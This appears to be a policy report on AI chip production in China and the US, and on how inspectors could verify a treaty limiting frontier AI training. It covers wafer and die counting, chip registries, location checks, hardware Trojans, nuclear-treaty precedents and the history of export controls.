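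The main limit on Huawei's production in 2026 is memory. Epoch AI estimates the year's output as follows.

| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

Only 16 per cent of the chips would have Chinese HBM. Most of the foreign HBM dates from the last months of 2024, when Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks before American controls took effect. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Its figures for smuggling are much less certain, because they come from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two distributors.

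Later reports suggest that even 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high an estimate. In late November, no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume (Downing 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*). In early December, Huawei asked prospective customers for its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, to bring their own HBM (Peddie 2026, *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*). Huawei had earlier brought that chip forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027, but this will help little if buyers cannot find the memory. Its researchers are due to present a design for HBM with a connection twice as wide as HBM4's, but the design will not relieve a shortage of factory capacity.

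For a treaty, though, China's share of the world market matters less than the number of chips it can make. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM have the rated performance of about 120,000 H100s. Together, they could repeat Grok 4's training in about two months, or somewhat longer with Huawei's weaker software. Denying chips to China would therefore already be too late to rule out a training run of that size, so a treaty to limit frontier AI would need inspectors in Chinese plants.

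### Making chips without EUV

Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process in nanometres, and a smaller number means more transistors in the same area. SMIC cannot buy EUV machines because of export controls, so it uses older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose longer-wavelength light prints coarser lines. To print finer lines, SMIC splits the pattern for a single layer across several passes. More passes mean fewer wafers a day, higher costs and a greater chance of error.

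The resulting chips are usable but inferior. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished chip. A comparable chip takes about three months at TSMC.

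SMIC has plenty of wafers, however. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) forecast that SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei would need at most 20,000 of them to make millions of Ascend dies a month. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used 12 per cent of the world's advanced wafers for AI chips in 2025, which was about 400,000, or 33,000 a month. SMIC's capacity is already larger than that. Although each SMIC wafer carries half as many transistors and fewer working dies, and phone chips need some of the capacity, a shortage of logic dies is not what limits Huawei's output in 2026.

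Large dies are a particular problem for SMIC. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of dies without one is roughly

*Y* = e^(−*DA*),

where *D* is the number of defects per unit of area and *A* is the die's area. Epoch AI takes a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres and assumes that 70 per cent of the dies work. With the same density of defects, only 12 per cent of dies of 800 square millimetres would work. This is probably why Huawei gave the 950 two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, where the 910C has two of about 665. By the same formula, the change raises the share of working dies from 18 to 35 per cent.

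Huawei lacks EUV, so its long-term plan is to stack logic dies, fitting two layers of older transistors into the area of one. It expects to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, according to Caixin's *Huawei's Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026). Stacking makes defects a bigger problem because both layers have to work. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about half of the stacked phone chips would work, but only one or two in a hundred stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies would.

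Stacking is one of the few routes open to Huawei, because Chinese firms can still buy most of the machines for bonding the layers. Getting it to work on large, hot AI chips is much harder than on phones, so Huawei is starting with phones and does not plan a stacked Ascend until 2030. Nvidia will probably stack its chips in 2028, using a much denser process.

### When could China supply itself?

Estimates of when China could supply its own AI chips run from now to after 2036, mainly because people mean different things by self-supply. China can already make some AI chips from Chinese logic dies and Chinese memory, but it relies on foreign machines to do so. Epoch AI projects that China won't make enough chips to rival Nvidia until after 2030 at the earliest. Making the most advanced chips entirely on Chinese machines would take longest, because it requires a Chinese EUV machine.

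Epoch AI's projections for memory assume rapid growth. CXMT had enough capacity to start 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects 100,000 in 2028. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would then make about a million H100-equivalents a year, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI divides the gap into two factors, the amount of usable HBM each company has and the computing power it gets from each gigabyte:

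- in 2026, 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200
- in 2028, 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Nvidia's advantage in memory shrinks quickly in this projection, but its advantage in chip speed more than triples. Huawei does better when output is measured by memory speed, which often matters more for running models than for training them. By that measure, it reaches about 3 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2028.

Epoch AI also tested more favourable assumptions. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as China makes would raise Huawei's output to about 11 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028, but it would cost over $40 billion, which Epoch AI considers implausible. An optimistic expansion of Chinese memory plants would let Huawei make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counted a similar amount, just over 15 million H100-equivalents,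 across all the AI chips in the world when it was published. Even if China stayed far behind commercially, it could still have far more chips than a forbidden training run would need.

The machines will take longer. China began producing its own advanced DUV machines in July 2026, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese firms make about five lithography machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, and that a Chinese EUV prototype has yet to make a chip.

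In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a light source for an EUV machine. It produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production, according to Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, explains that a light source is only one part of the machine and that this one falls far short of what a commercial fab needs. The experts Jo cites doubt that China can build a viable machine in the next decade. Epoch AI says only that China is unlikely to have one before 2030.

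Such announcements are poor evidence of progress. Ahn Jin-ho, a professor at Hanyang University in South Korea who specialises in EUV, told Jo that they may be meant partly to persuade the United States and its allies that controls are pointless. China announced a DUV machine several years ago, and Ahn has not yet heard of anyone using it in mass production. A second Korean professor said that state-funded projects are under pressure to show results. Figures for finished chips and usable memory are harder to exaggerate, and by those measures China is further behind than the announcements suggest.

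### Do the controls slow China or push it forward?

Supporters of export controls point out that Huawei's chips are slower because SMIC lacks EUV machines, and that Huawei makes fewer of them because it is short of HBM. Epoch AI concludes that the controls have made it much harder, slower and more expensive for Huawei to compete, though they have not stopped it. Chinese AI companies still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them. The Council on Foreign Relations cites the gap in quality between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips as a reason to keep the controls.

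Critics argue that the controls created a protected market for Huawei. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero, while Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026. Those sales can pay for research, and they also give Huawei demanding customers. Nvidia's software improved over many years as leading AI companies found its faults. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could now do the same for Huawei, although the process has barely started.

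There are also signs that China is investing in ways around the controls. Its share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of machines for bonding dies, rose from 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), published in the state-run newspaper Global Times, lists advances in memory, processors and equipment made as American restrictions tightened.

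That list shows that China kept making progress under the controls, but not that the controls caused that progress, since China might have moved as fast or faster with foreign machines.

Much of the disagreement goes away when the controls on each type of good are considered separately. The critics' argument is strongest for finished chips, because banning their sale gives Huawei customers it would otherwise lose to Nvidia. A ban on HBM or EUV machines deprives Huawei of what it needs to supply those customers. Samsung alone shipped about 7 million HBM stacks to China in December 2024, just before the controls closed that trade, and two years later Huawei is asking buyers to find their own HBM. The evidence suggests that the controls on memory and machines will hold China back for the next few years. Nobody can yet tell whether they will leave China with a stronger chip industry in the late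 2030s than it would have had without them.

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors but level with China in AI models.

### Could a state hide a fab?

Koopmanschap and Barten think no one could secretly build a fab for frontier AI chips today, because the plant would be too large and complex to go unnoticed. They expect this to remain true for some years. This is a judgement, as they do not estimate the size or cost of the smallest plant that could make these chips.

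China's experience supports the claim that starting production would be difficult. Its industry has had state funding, years of access to foreign suppliers and no need for secrecy, yet it still cannot make enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A hidden programme would have to solve the same problems while concealing its purchases, staff and power supply. Huawei's own fabs are an encouraging precedent for inspectors because SemiAnalysis knew in 2025 that Huawei was building them, although export controls did not yet cover them all.

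The concentration of EUV machines is weaker protection than it seems, because SMIC makes AI chips without them. A secret fab could use DUV machines, which are far more common, and it would not need to process many wafers. A standard 300-millimetre wafer fits about 140 dies the size of those in the Ascend 950. If 35 per cent of them worked, one wafer would yield enough dies for 25 chips, or about 13 H100-equivalents. A cluster equal to 100,000 H100s would take about 8,000 wafers, which SMIC could begin processing in about four days at its forecast 2026 capacity.

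Those figures make a secret fab look less likely, because a cheating state could more easily divert about 1 per cent of the yearly output of a fab that inspectors already know about. Whether inspectors would notice depends on how accurately they count that fab's output.

Memory could come from a hidden stockpile. Each 910C needs eight HBM stacks of the kind Chinese firms bought in 2024. DeepSeek rates the chip at 60 per cent of an H100, so a cluster equal to 100,000 H100s would need about 167,000 910Cs and 1.3 million stacks, a tenth of what those firms accumulated in a few months. A treaty that began counting chips as they left the fab would miss parts bought earlier, so states would have to declare stocks of HBM and loose dies as well as finished chips.

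Secret fabs become a more serious worry if the treaty's limit is very low. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets the limit at sixteen H100-equivalents. Two wafers could supply the logic dies for that many, so a small experimental line might be enough if it could run a 7-nanometre process. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that a falling limit would eventually make secret fabs feasible, but they argue that even then a small fab would be larger and easier to find than the cluster it supplies.

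Their remedy is to track chipmaking machines as well as chips. Until recently that mostly meant following sales by ASML and a few other foreign suppliers. Now that China makes its own DUV machines, inspectors would also have to visit Chinese toolmakers, though at five machines a year they would have few to count.

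## How would inspectors follow a chip from the factory to the data centre?

Inspectors would count wafers, dies and memory at the factories, give each finished chip an identity, and check that it reaches the data centre listed in a registry and stays there. Scher and colleagues leave the details to a future annex of their treaty. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a possible procedure based mostly on methods from nuclear arms control. Baker offers it as evidence that such checks are possible but does not recommend them.

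### Counting wafers and dies

Each government would first declare its plants, including what they make and which machines they contain. Inspectors would compare the floor plans with the buildings to check for production lines in undeclared rooms. They would also compare each plant's purchases of machines and materials with its declared output. Companies would want to keep their layouts and expansion plans confidential.

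A detailed declaration is useful even when a government lies, because it gives inspectors more to check. Baker cites Syria, which told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it had bought barite, a dense mineral, to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals. But the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration.

Inspectors would next count the wafers. Fabs already number their wafers and move them between machines in sealed pods, but inspectors would need a count that the fab could not edit. Baker suggests fitting instruments to the chipmaking machines or their power supplies. A wafer holds about 60 of the largest AI dies but more than 400 phone dies, so a camera could distinguish most AI wafers from phone wafers without revealing the circuits. This method would fail if designers split AI chips into many small dies.

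Inspectors would count the wafers entering and leaving the fab. If fewer left than entered, some might have broken, or someone might have taken them. Inspectors would not need the temperatures, gases and timings of the manufacturing process, which a fab guards closely, but the wafer count would still reveal how much each customer had ordered.

Before a wafer is cut up, a machine touches each die with fine probes and records on a map which ones work. After cutting, another machine picks out the working dies and leaves the rejects behind. Inspectors would want to see both the map and the rejects, because it is easy to hide working chips among the scrap when outsiders do not know how many dies should fail. Chip makers are reluctant to disclose the share of dies that work, because customers could use it to estimate costs and bargain over prices.

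### An illustrative count

Suppose a fab processes 10,000 wafers with 60 large dies on each, or 600,000 dies in all, and 70 per cent of them work. The plant falsely records 6,000 working dies as scrap, which is 1 per cent of all the dies, and someone takes them away. If those dies became chips as fast as the H100 and ran at half speed, the time they would need to perform 10²⁴ FLOP is

10²⁴ ÷ (6,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 167,000 seconds, or about two days.

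That is the largest training run that Scher and colleagues would allow. Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, the same theft would matter much less, because the 6,000 chips would need more than five years to reach it.

The fab would report that 69 per cent of its dies worked, rather than 70 per cent. Chance alone would change the number of working dies in a batch this large by only a few hundred. But the share that work also drifts as engineers adjust the process, so a fall of one percentage point would look ordinary.

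Inspectors would therefore have to check the rejects. The records would list 186,000 of them, of which 6,000, or 3.2 per cent, would be missing. By Shavit's sampling formula, inspectors who asked to see 71 rejects chosen at random would have a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one that was missing. The plant might fill the gaps with dummies, so inspectors would also need to test whether each die matched its entry on the map. They would have to see broken wafers too, because with 42 working dies on each wafer, a plant could hide 6,000 by reporting 143 whole wafers as broken.

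Counts at other plants provide a separate check. Assume that each chip needs one die and six HBM stacks, and that packaging spoils nothing.

| Item | Declared | Actual | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies printed | 600,000 | 600,000 | 0 |
| Working dies | 414,000 | 420,000 | 6,000 |
| HBM stacks used | 2,484,000 | 2,520,000 | 36,000 |
| Packaged chips | 414,000 | 420,000 | 6,000 |

The memory maker's sales records would show 36,000 more stacks than the declared chips contain. A count at the exit of the packaging line would show 6,000 extra chips. If the cheater packaged the chips at a secret plant instead, the memory would still have to be shipped there, and inspectors could ask where it had gone.

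In practice, packaging spoils some parts. A false claim that 1.4 per cent of the stacks were spoiled would hide the memory gap, so inspectors would need to count the spoiled stacks too.

To hide the chips completely, the cheat would need consistent false records at the fab, the memory maker and the packaging plant. That would be difficult if the fab were in Taiwan and the memory maker in South Korea. It would be easier for a government with all three kinds of plant on its own territory, as China may have once its HBM production grows.

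Undeclared HBM from the stockpile Chinese firms built up in late 2024 would also close the memory gap of 36,000 stacks, which is only about 0.3 per cent of what they bought. Inspectors would then have to rely on their checks of rejects and packaging plants.

### Identity and the registry

The packaging plant is a natural place to give each chip an identity. The simplest identity is a serial number, but a forger could put the same number on another chip. A private key is harder to copy. It is a secret number stored inside the chip and used to sign messages, and others can check the signature without learning the key. Nvidia's H100 already has a private key.

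Chip makers would not want to give inspectors the keys, because the same security features can protect customers' data. If inspectors read the same identity from two chips, or an identity that was not in the registry, they would have to investigate.

Each chip would then enter the registry, which governments could set up in less than a year, according to MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Confidentiality may be a harder problem than the technology, because a full registry would show how much computing power every company and military owned. As a compromise, owners could submit encrypted entries and unlock only those that inspectors select.

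Honest mistakes would be common, because operators of large clusters regularly replace faulty chips and a technician might swap one without updating its entry. Inspectors would need a deadline for corrections and a record of earlier mistakes to tell carelessness from a pattern of missing chips.

### Shipping, installation and destruction

Finished chips usually go to a server assembler and then to a data centre. Inspectors could put numbered, tamper-evident seals on the crates before each trip, and the recipient could check the seals and serial numbers on arrival. Baker would add video cameras, GPS devices and security for the vehicles. Each company would sign for what it received, so if a crate disappeared, inspectors would know who had it last.

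Companies would want to keep the routes secret, because a lorry carrying 100 eight-chip servers would hold H100s worth about $25 million at 2025 prices. Inspectors would have to recount a shipment if its seal was broken, but a late delivery might have an innocent explanation.

At the data centre, inspectors would choose serial numbers at random from the registry and ask to see those chips. Baker suggests that chips should have to stay at a site for a minimum period. Otherwise, an operator could always say that a missing chip had just left.

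Inspectors would search separately for undeclared chips. They would count the chips in the server rooms, compare the building with its plans, and watch the exits in case staff moved chips from room to room ahead of them. Cameras could record activity between visits.

Operators would want to protect their models, their customers' data and the design of their clusters. Reading a chip's serial number reveals none of these, but inspectors might have to interrupt some work to do it. Baker's cost estimate assumes that examining one chip puts a hundred out of use for a day. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites New START, the US–Russian nuclear weapons treaty, as a precedent for such limited inspections. Its inspectors counted the warheads on missiles during a fixed number of structured visits.

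When a chip reaches the end of its life, inspectors would check its identity, watch its destruction and close its entry in the registry. They would need to avoid certifying the destruction of a chip that someone has repaired and put back into use. The owner might not want these checks to reveal how often its chips fail.

Baker mentions storing old chips until they are obsolete as a cheaper alternative. That would not suit a treaty with a fixed training limit, because an old chip still works as fast as it did when it was new.

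### Chips that report their own location

Chips could also help inspectors check their location after sale. A server at a known place sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its private key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so if the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip's distance *d* from the server is at most

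*d* = 150*t* kilometres.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. If a server in Kuala Lumpur sent the chip a message and received the reply within five milliseconds, the chip would have to be within 750 kilometres of the server, so it could not be in China.

Someone cheating can delay a chip's reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, as long as nobody has copied its key. A slow reply shows very little, because ordinary networks are often slow. *AI compute governance: verifying AI chip location*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports delays measured in British Columbia in 2024. Microsoft's cloud servers replied so slowly that, judging by delay alone, they could have been across the Pacific. More servers close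 to the declared sites would reduce such false alarms.

By late 2026, developers had successfully demonstrated the technique on H100s, according to Transformer, and Nvidia had built it into software that customers could choose to install. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that the software uses the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, and that it would be available first for Blackwell chips. Nvidia presents the software mainly as a way for data-centre operators to monitor the health of their chips.

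The industry disputes how ready the technique is for compulsory use. US congressman Bill Foster, who supports a bill requiring location checks, said in November 2026 that Nvidia had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." A demonstration with a willing customer supports Foster's view that the technique can work, but it is weak evidence that it would work on millions of chips whose owners might want to defeat it.

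Estimates of the timetable also differ because of who those owners are. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar includes delay measurement among the checks that the United States could introduce in about a year. Avellar aims to make smuggling more expensive, and an imperfect check can do that. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* allows two to four years because it assumes that the most capable governments will try to cheat.

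The most serious weakness is the chip's private key, because anyone who extracted it could have another device near the server answer in the chip's place. According to *Mechanisms to Verify*, existing chips are probably not secure enough against a powerful state, and more secure ones would take at least two more years to develop.

It may be quicker to put existing chips in sealed cases, each with a small secure processor that would disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. The same report estimates one to two years to develop such a case and another year to make and fit enough of them, though someone would first have to find the chips.

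Location checks also need a working connection. They show little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, as Avellar points out, and nothing about unplugged chips. The treaty would therefore need to require an inspection whenever a chip fails to respond. Avellar suggests using delay checks first and sending an inspector or requesting live video when something looks wrong. Video is cheaper than a visit, but a cheat could stage it or generate it with AI.

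A treaty also needs more precision than an export control. An export official may only need to know that a chip is in Malaysia rather than China, but a treaty inspector needs to know that it is in the declared data centre rather than a warehouse across the road. An uncertainty of one millisecond in the measured delay corresponds to 150 kilometres, so delay checks could raise an alarm between visits but could not replace them.

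### Can inspectors trust the hardware?

A chip's report about itself is only as reliable as its hardware. A hostile designer or manufacturer could add a hidden circuit, known as a hardware Trojan, that leaks the private key or switches off the reporting. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) explains that attackers can insert these circuits at several stages of production. It also lists overproduction, where a factory makes more chips than it admits, as a known industry risk.

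A hidden circuit, or hardware Trojan, is hard to find because normal tests may never produce the signal that activates it. Engineers can take a chip apart layer by layer and compare it with the design, but this destroys the chip and leaves some doubt about the chips they haven't examined. Measuring power use can reveal a large change, but a small one may be indistinguishable from normal variation between chips. Researchers have also trained neural networks to look for Trojans in images of a chip's layout.

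*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford study, examines possible attacks from design to manufacturing and the defences against them. It finds that no single technique gives enough protection and recommends combining several, with the strictest checks for the chips where a successful attack would do the most damage. It also suggests neutral outside bodies to carry out the checks, and ways for companies to share evidence without revealing trade secrets.

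High-end AI chips would presumably get the strictest checks under a treaty, and both the United States and China would have reason to want them. According to The Decoder, China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in its chips, and Nvidia denies that there are any. American inspectors would have similar doubts about a chip from a Chinese fab.

The Oxford findings are a good reason to begin with inspectors, seals and cameras, because a hidden circuit cannot change how many chips an inspector counts on a shelf. Such a circuit becomes a serious danger if governments withdraw the inspectors and rely on data from the chips themselves.

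### The missile-plant precedent

The closest precedent for watching a factory gate is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated more than 2,600 missiles. Each country stationed inspectors at the gates of certain plants in the other to check that no banned missiles left. Baker counts three such sites, with 30 inspectors living and working near them.

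The inspectors stayed outside the plants, so they could do their work without seeing how anyone built a missile. They monitored the fence and made sure that anything large enough to hold a banned missile left through a few designated exits, where they could measure or weigh the load and, if necessary, X-ray it. Under the treaty, the two governments agreed to allow foreign inspectors at their military plants for thirteen years.

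The method suits chips less well because they are small. The 6,000 dies in the example would weigh about nine kilograms and fit in a rucksack, assuming each is the size of an H100's die and as thick as a standard wafer. To stop them at the gate, inspectors would have to search every worker and parcel at a plant that also ships large numbers of phone chips.

Gate checks would be more useful at later stages, once the 6,000 chips had been built into 750 heavy servers of eight chips each. At the fab and the packaging plant, inspectors would have to count inside the building, which the INF inspectors did not need to do, and companies would have more secrets to protect.

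After the gate inspections ended, Russia broke the INF Treaty by developing a banned missile. According to Baker, the United States publicly accused Russia about five years after development began. Baker still thinks the United States probably discovered the violation before Russia gained a large advantage. Five years would be far too slow for a treaty that a cheat could break with a two-month training run.

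### The nuclear safeguards precedent

Nuclear safeguards are closer to the proposed chip registry. Governments declare their uranium and plutonium, and IAEA inspectors check the accounts. According to Scher and colleagues, the agency uses more than 1,400 cameras, 400 sensors (including radiation sensors) and 23,000 seals. If a seal is intact and the camera footage shows that nobody has approached, inspectors can rely on their previous count.

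Nuclear inspections have a good record at declared sites. Baker found no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a site under full safeguards, although Iraq and Yugoslavia made plans to do so. Inspectors have been less successful at finding undeclared sites. The IAEA learned of secret facilities in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly from intelligence agencies, and negotiators of a chip treaty should expect its inspectors to have the same difficulty.

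Chip inspectors' work would be harder than nuclear inspectors' in several ways. Uranium and plutonium give off radiation, and enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth, but a hidden chip leaves no comparable trace. Nuclear inspectors also have no experience of checking what a computer is doing. Baker adds that governments negotiated nuclear controls after seeing what the weapons could do, whereas some of the dangers of AI are still speculative.

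Chip production is far more concentrated than uranium mining and processing, which would also help inspectors. Chips are separate objects that inspectors can count exactly, while some nuclear plants handle powders and liquids, where small losses can fall within the measurement error.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative concludes that AI agreements resembling past treaties would be roughly as easy to verify as those treaties were, which is encouraging for declared chips. Baker goes further and tentatively calls the proposed system highly reliable, with at least five layers of checks against a large hidden stock of chips. Nobody has tested the system, and some layers could fail together if one government controlled the factories, transport and data centres.

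### How many sites and inspectors?

*Mechanisms to Verify* counts fewer than 20 plants that make the logic dies for the most advanced AI chips. Scher and colleagues think that only two or three of these plants run the TSMC process behind most of those chips. Baker cites estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centres in the early 2020s, many of which would not have had advanced AI chips.

A rough staffing estimate can use 30 inspectors per factory, as under the INF Treaty, and two per large data centre, the number of resident inspectors that American regulators place at a nuclear power plant. The number of memory, packaging and server plants in the table is an assumption.

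| Type of site | Sites | Inspectors at each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced fabs | 20 | 30 | 600 |
| Memory, packaging and server plants | 20 | 30 | 600 |
| Large data centres | 100 to 1,000 | 2 | 200 to 2,000 |

The total is between 1,400 and 3,200 inspectors, not counting laboratory staff, analysts or people looking for hidden sites. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because it is based on inspectors who do different work. The INF inspectors watched a fence and did not have to count anything inside it, and the inspectors at American power plants check for safety rather than for cheating by a government.

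The number of visits looks manageable. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, enough for monthly visits to 240 sites. Baker estimates that the costs would be comparable with those of nuclear safeguards, assuming that inspectors can monitor fabs without stopping production. Halting the machines to count wafers could make the costs much higher.

Inspectors would have to check far more chips to catch a small violation than a large one. Suppose the registry lists 20 million chips and 6,000 are missing from their declared places. Checking about 7,700 at random would give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. This would be a modest task, since Baker estimates that IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year. If only sixteen chips were missing, enough for a cluster at the limit set by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would have to check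 nearly three million for the same chance. To catch violations that small, they would have to depend on seals, cameras and informants.

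## What have export controls on AI chips achieved so far?

American export controls have made AI chips scarcer and more expensive in China, but Chinese developers have still trained models that are only months behind the best American models. Smugglers brought in several hundred thousand restricted chips, and until November 2026 Chinese companies could legally rent more of them abroad.

### Which chips need a licence

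The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, puts AI chips on its control list mainly on the basis of two numbers. Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number.

Performance density is the TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced silicon in square millimetres. Without a density limit, a company could sell several small chips, each below the TPP limit, and let the buyer connect them.

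Since October 2023, BIS has listed any data-centre chip that has

- a TPP of at least 4,800, or
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia designed the H20, a chip for Chinese buyers, to stay under these limits. The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400. Its silicon covers about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9, just under the limit of 3.2. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, more than three times the highest limit.

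Neither number accounts for memory. The H20 exchanges data with its memory faster than the H100 does, so it runs trained models much better than its TPP suggests. The Commerce Department later restricted it anyway, partly for that reason.

A company that wants to export a listed chip applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and names the buyer and the intended use. BIS applies a presumption of denial to some buyers and decides case by case for others. The need for a licence depends on the buyer's nationality as well as the chip's destination. According to BIS's newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo already needed a licence wherever they took delivery.

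### Chips and machines made abroad

Most of the restricted chips are made in TSMC's fabs in Taiwan. American law applies to them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers a foreign-made item if its maker used certain American technology, software or machines. All the leading fabs use American machines. The rule applies to advanced AI chips whatever their destination, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

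The rule works only if the fab knows whose chips it is making. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend chip and found a die made by TSMC, which had been barred from supplying Huawei since 2020. The order had apparently come from Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer, which denied doing business with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that US officials estimated that there were more than two million such dies.

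Two million dies would be enough for a million Ascend 910Cs, which have two each. DeepSeek rated each chip at 60 per cent of an H100, so a million would equal about 600,000 H100s. The real number would be lower, because packaging spoils some dies and Huawei also needed memory for them. Even so, one deceived supplier may have given China nearly as much computing power as all the finished chips smuggled into the country.

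In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told chip manufacturers to presume that any advanced logic chip was a restricted data-centre chip unless the designer or packager could show otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is based in a restricted country or has owners there.

The United States needed the cooperation of allies to restrict exports of chipmaking machines, because ASML is Dutch and several other leading toolmakers are Japanese. Japan began to require licences for 23 kinds of equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands did so for ASML's more advanced DUV machines that September and for some older models a year later. It had never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China. The three countries' lists of controlled equipment differ because each government applies its own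 law.

China still buys a great deal of foreign chipmaking equipment. *China Loads Up On US Chip Tools Via Southeast Asia*, a Nikkei Asia analysis, found that the Netherlands and Japan remained its main foreign sources of critical machines in 2025. Direct imports from the United States fell by more than 34 per cent to about $2 billion, while imports from Singapore and Malaysia reached records of $5.7 billion and $3.4 billion. Many of these machines need no licence, so the figures are not evidence of lawbreaking. However, they show that direct shipments from the United States are a poor measure of how much American equipment China receives.

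### From October 2022 to November 2026

- **October 2022.** BIS restricts sales to China of chips that have a TPP of at least 4,800 and can also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. It restricts chipmaking equipment too. Nvidia responds with the A800 and H800, which have slower connections.
- **October 2023.** BIS drops the test of connection speed and adds performance density, which stops sales of the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designs the H20.
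- **December 2024.** BIS restricts high-bandwidth memory (HBM).
- **January to May 2025.** The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a system of licences for the whole world. The Trump administration announces in May that it will not enforce it.
- **April to July 2025.** The Commerce Department requires licences for the H20, which halts sales, and lifts the restriction three months later. China then restricts imports of the H20 itself.
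- **December 2025 to May 2026.** President Trump says he will allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia restarts production for them in March, and the government grants licences in May. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stay off limits.
- **November 2026.** BIS restricts remote access and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

Within about thirteen months, the US government went from blocking the H20 to licensing the H200, which does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and nearly seven times as fast as the H20. Few Chinese companies bought it. H200 sales in China made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), and Nvidia said the licences had attracted little interest.

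The shortage of legal Nvidia chips in China is partly Beijing's doing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling, notes that H20 sales did not resume after the US ban ended because Beijing had intervened. Meanwhile, Epoch AI found from its data on chip owners that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed.

### Renting chips abroad

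For most of this period, Chinese companies could rent chips in Malaysia or Thailand that they could not buy at home, receiving the results of the computation while the chips stayed abroad. BIS had decided in 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

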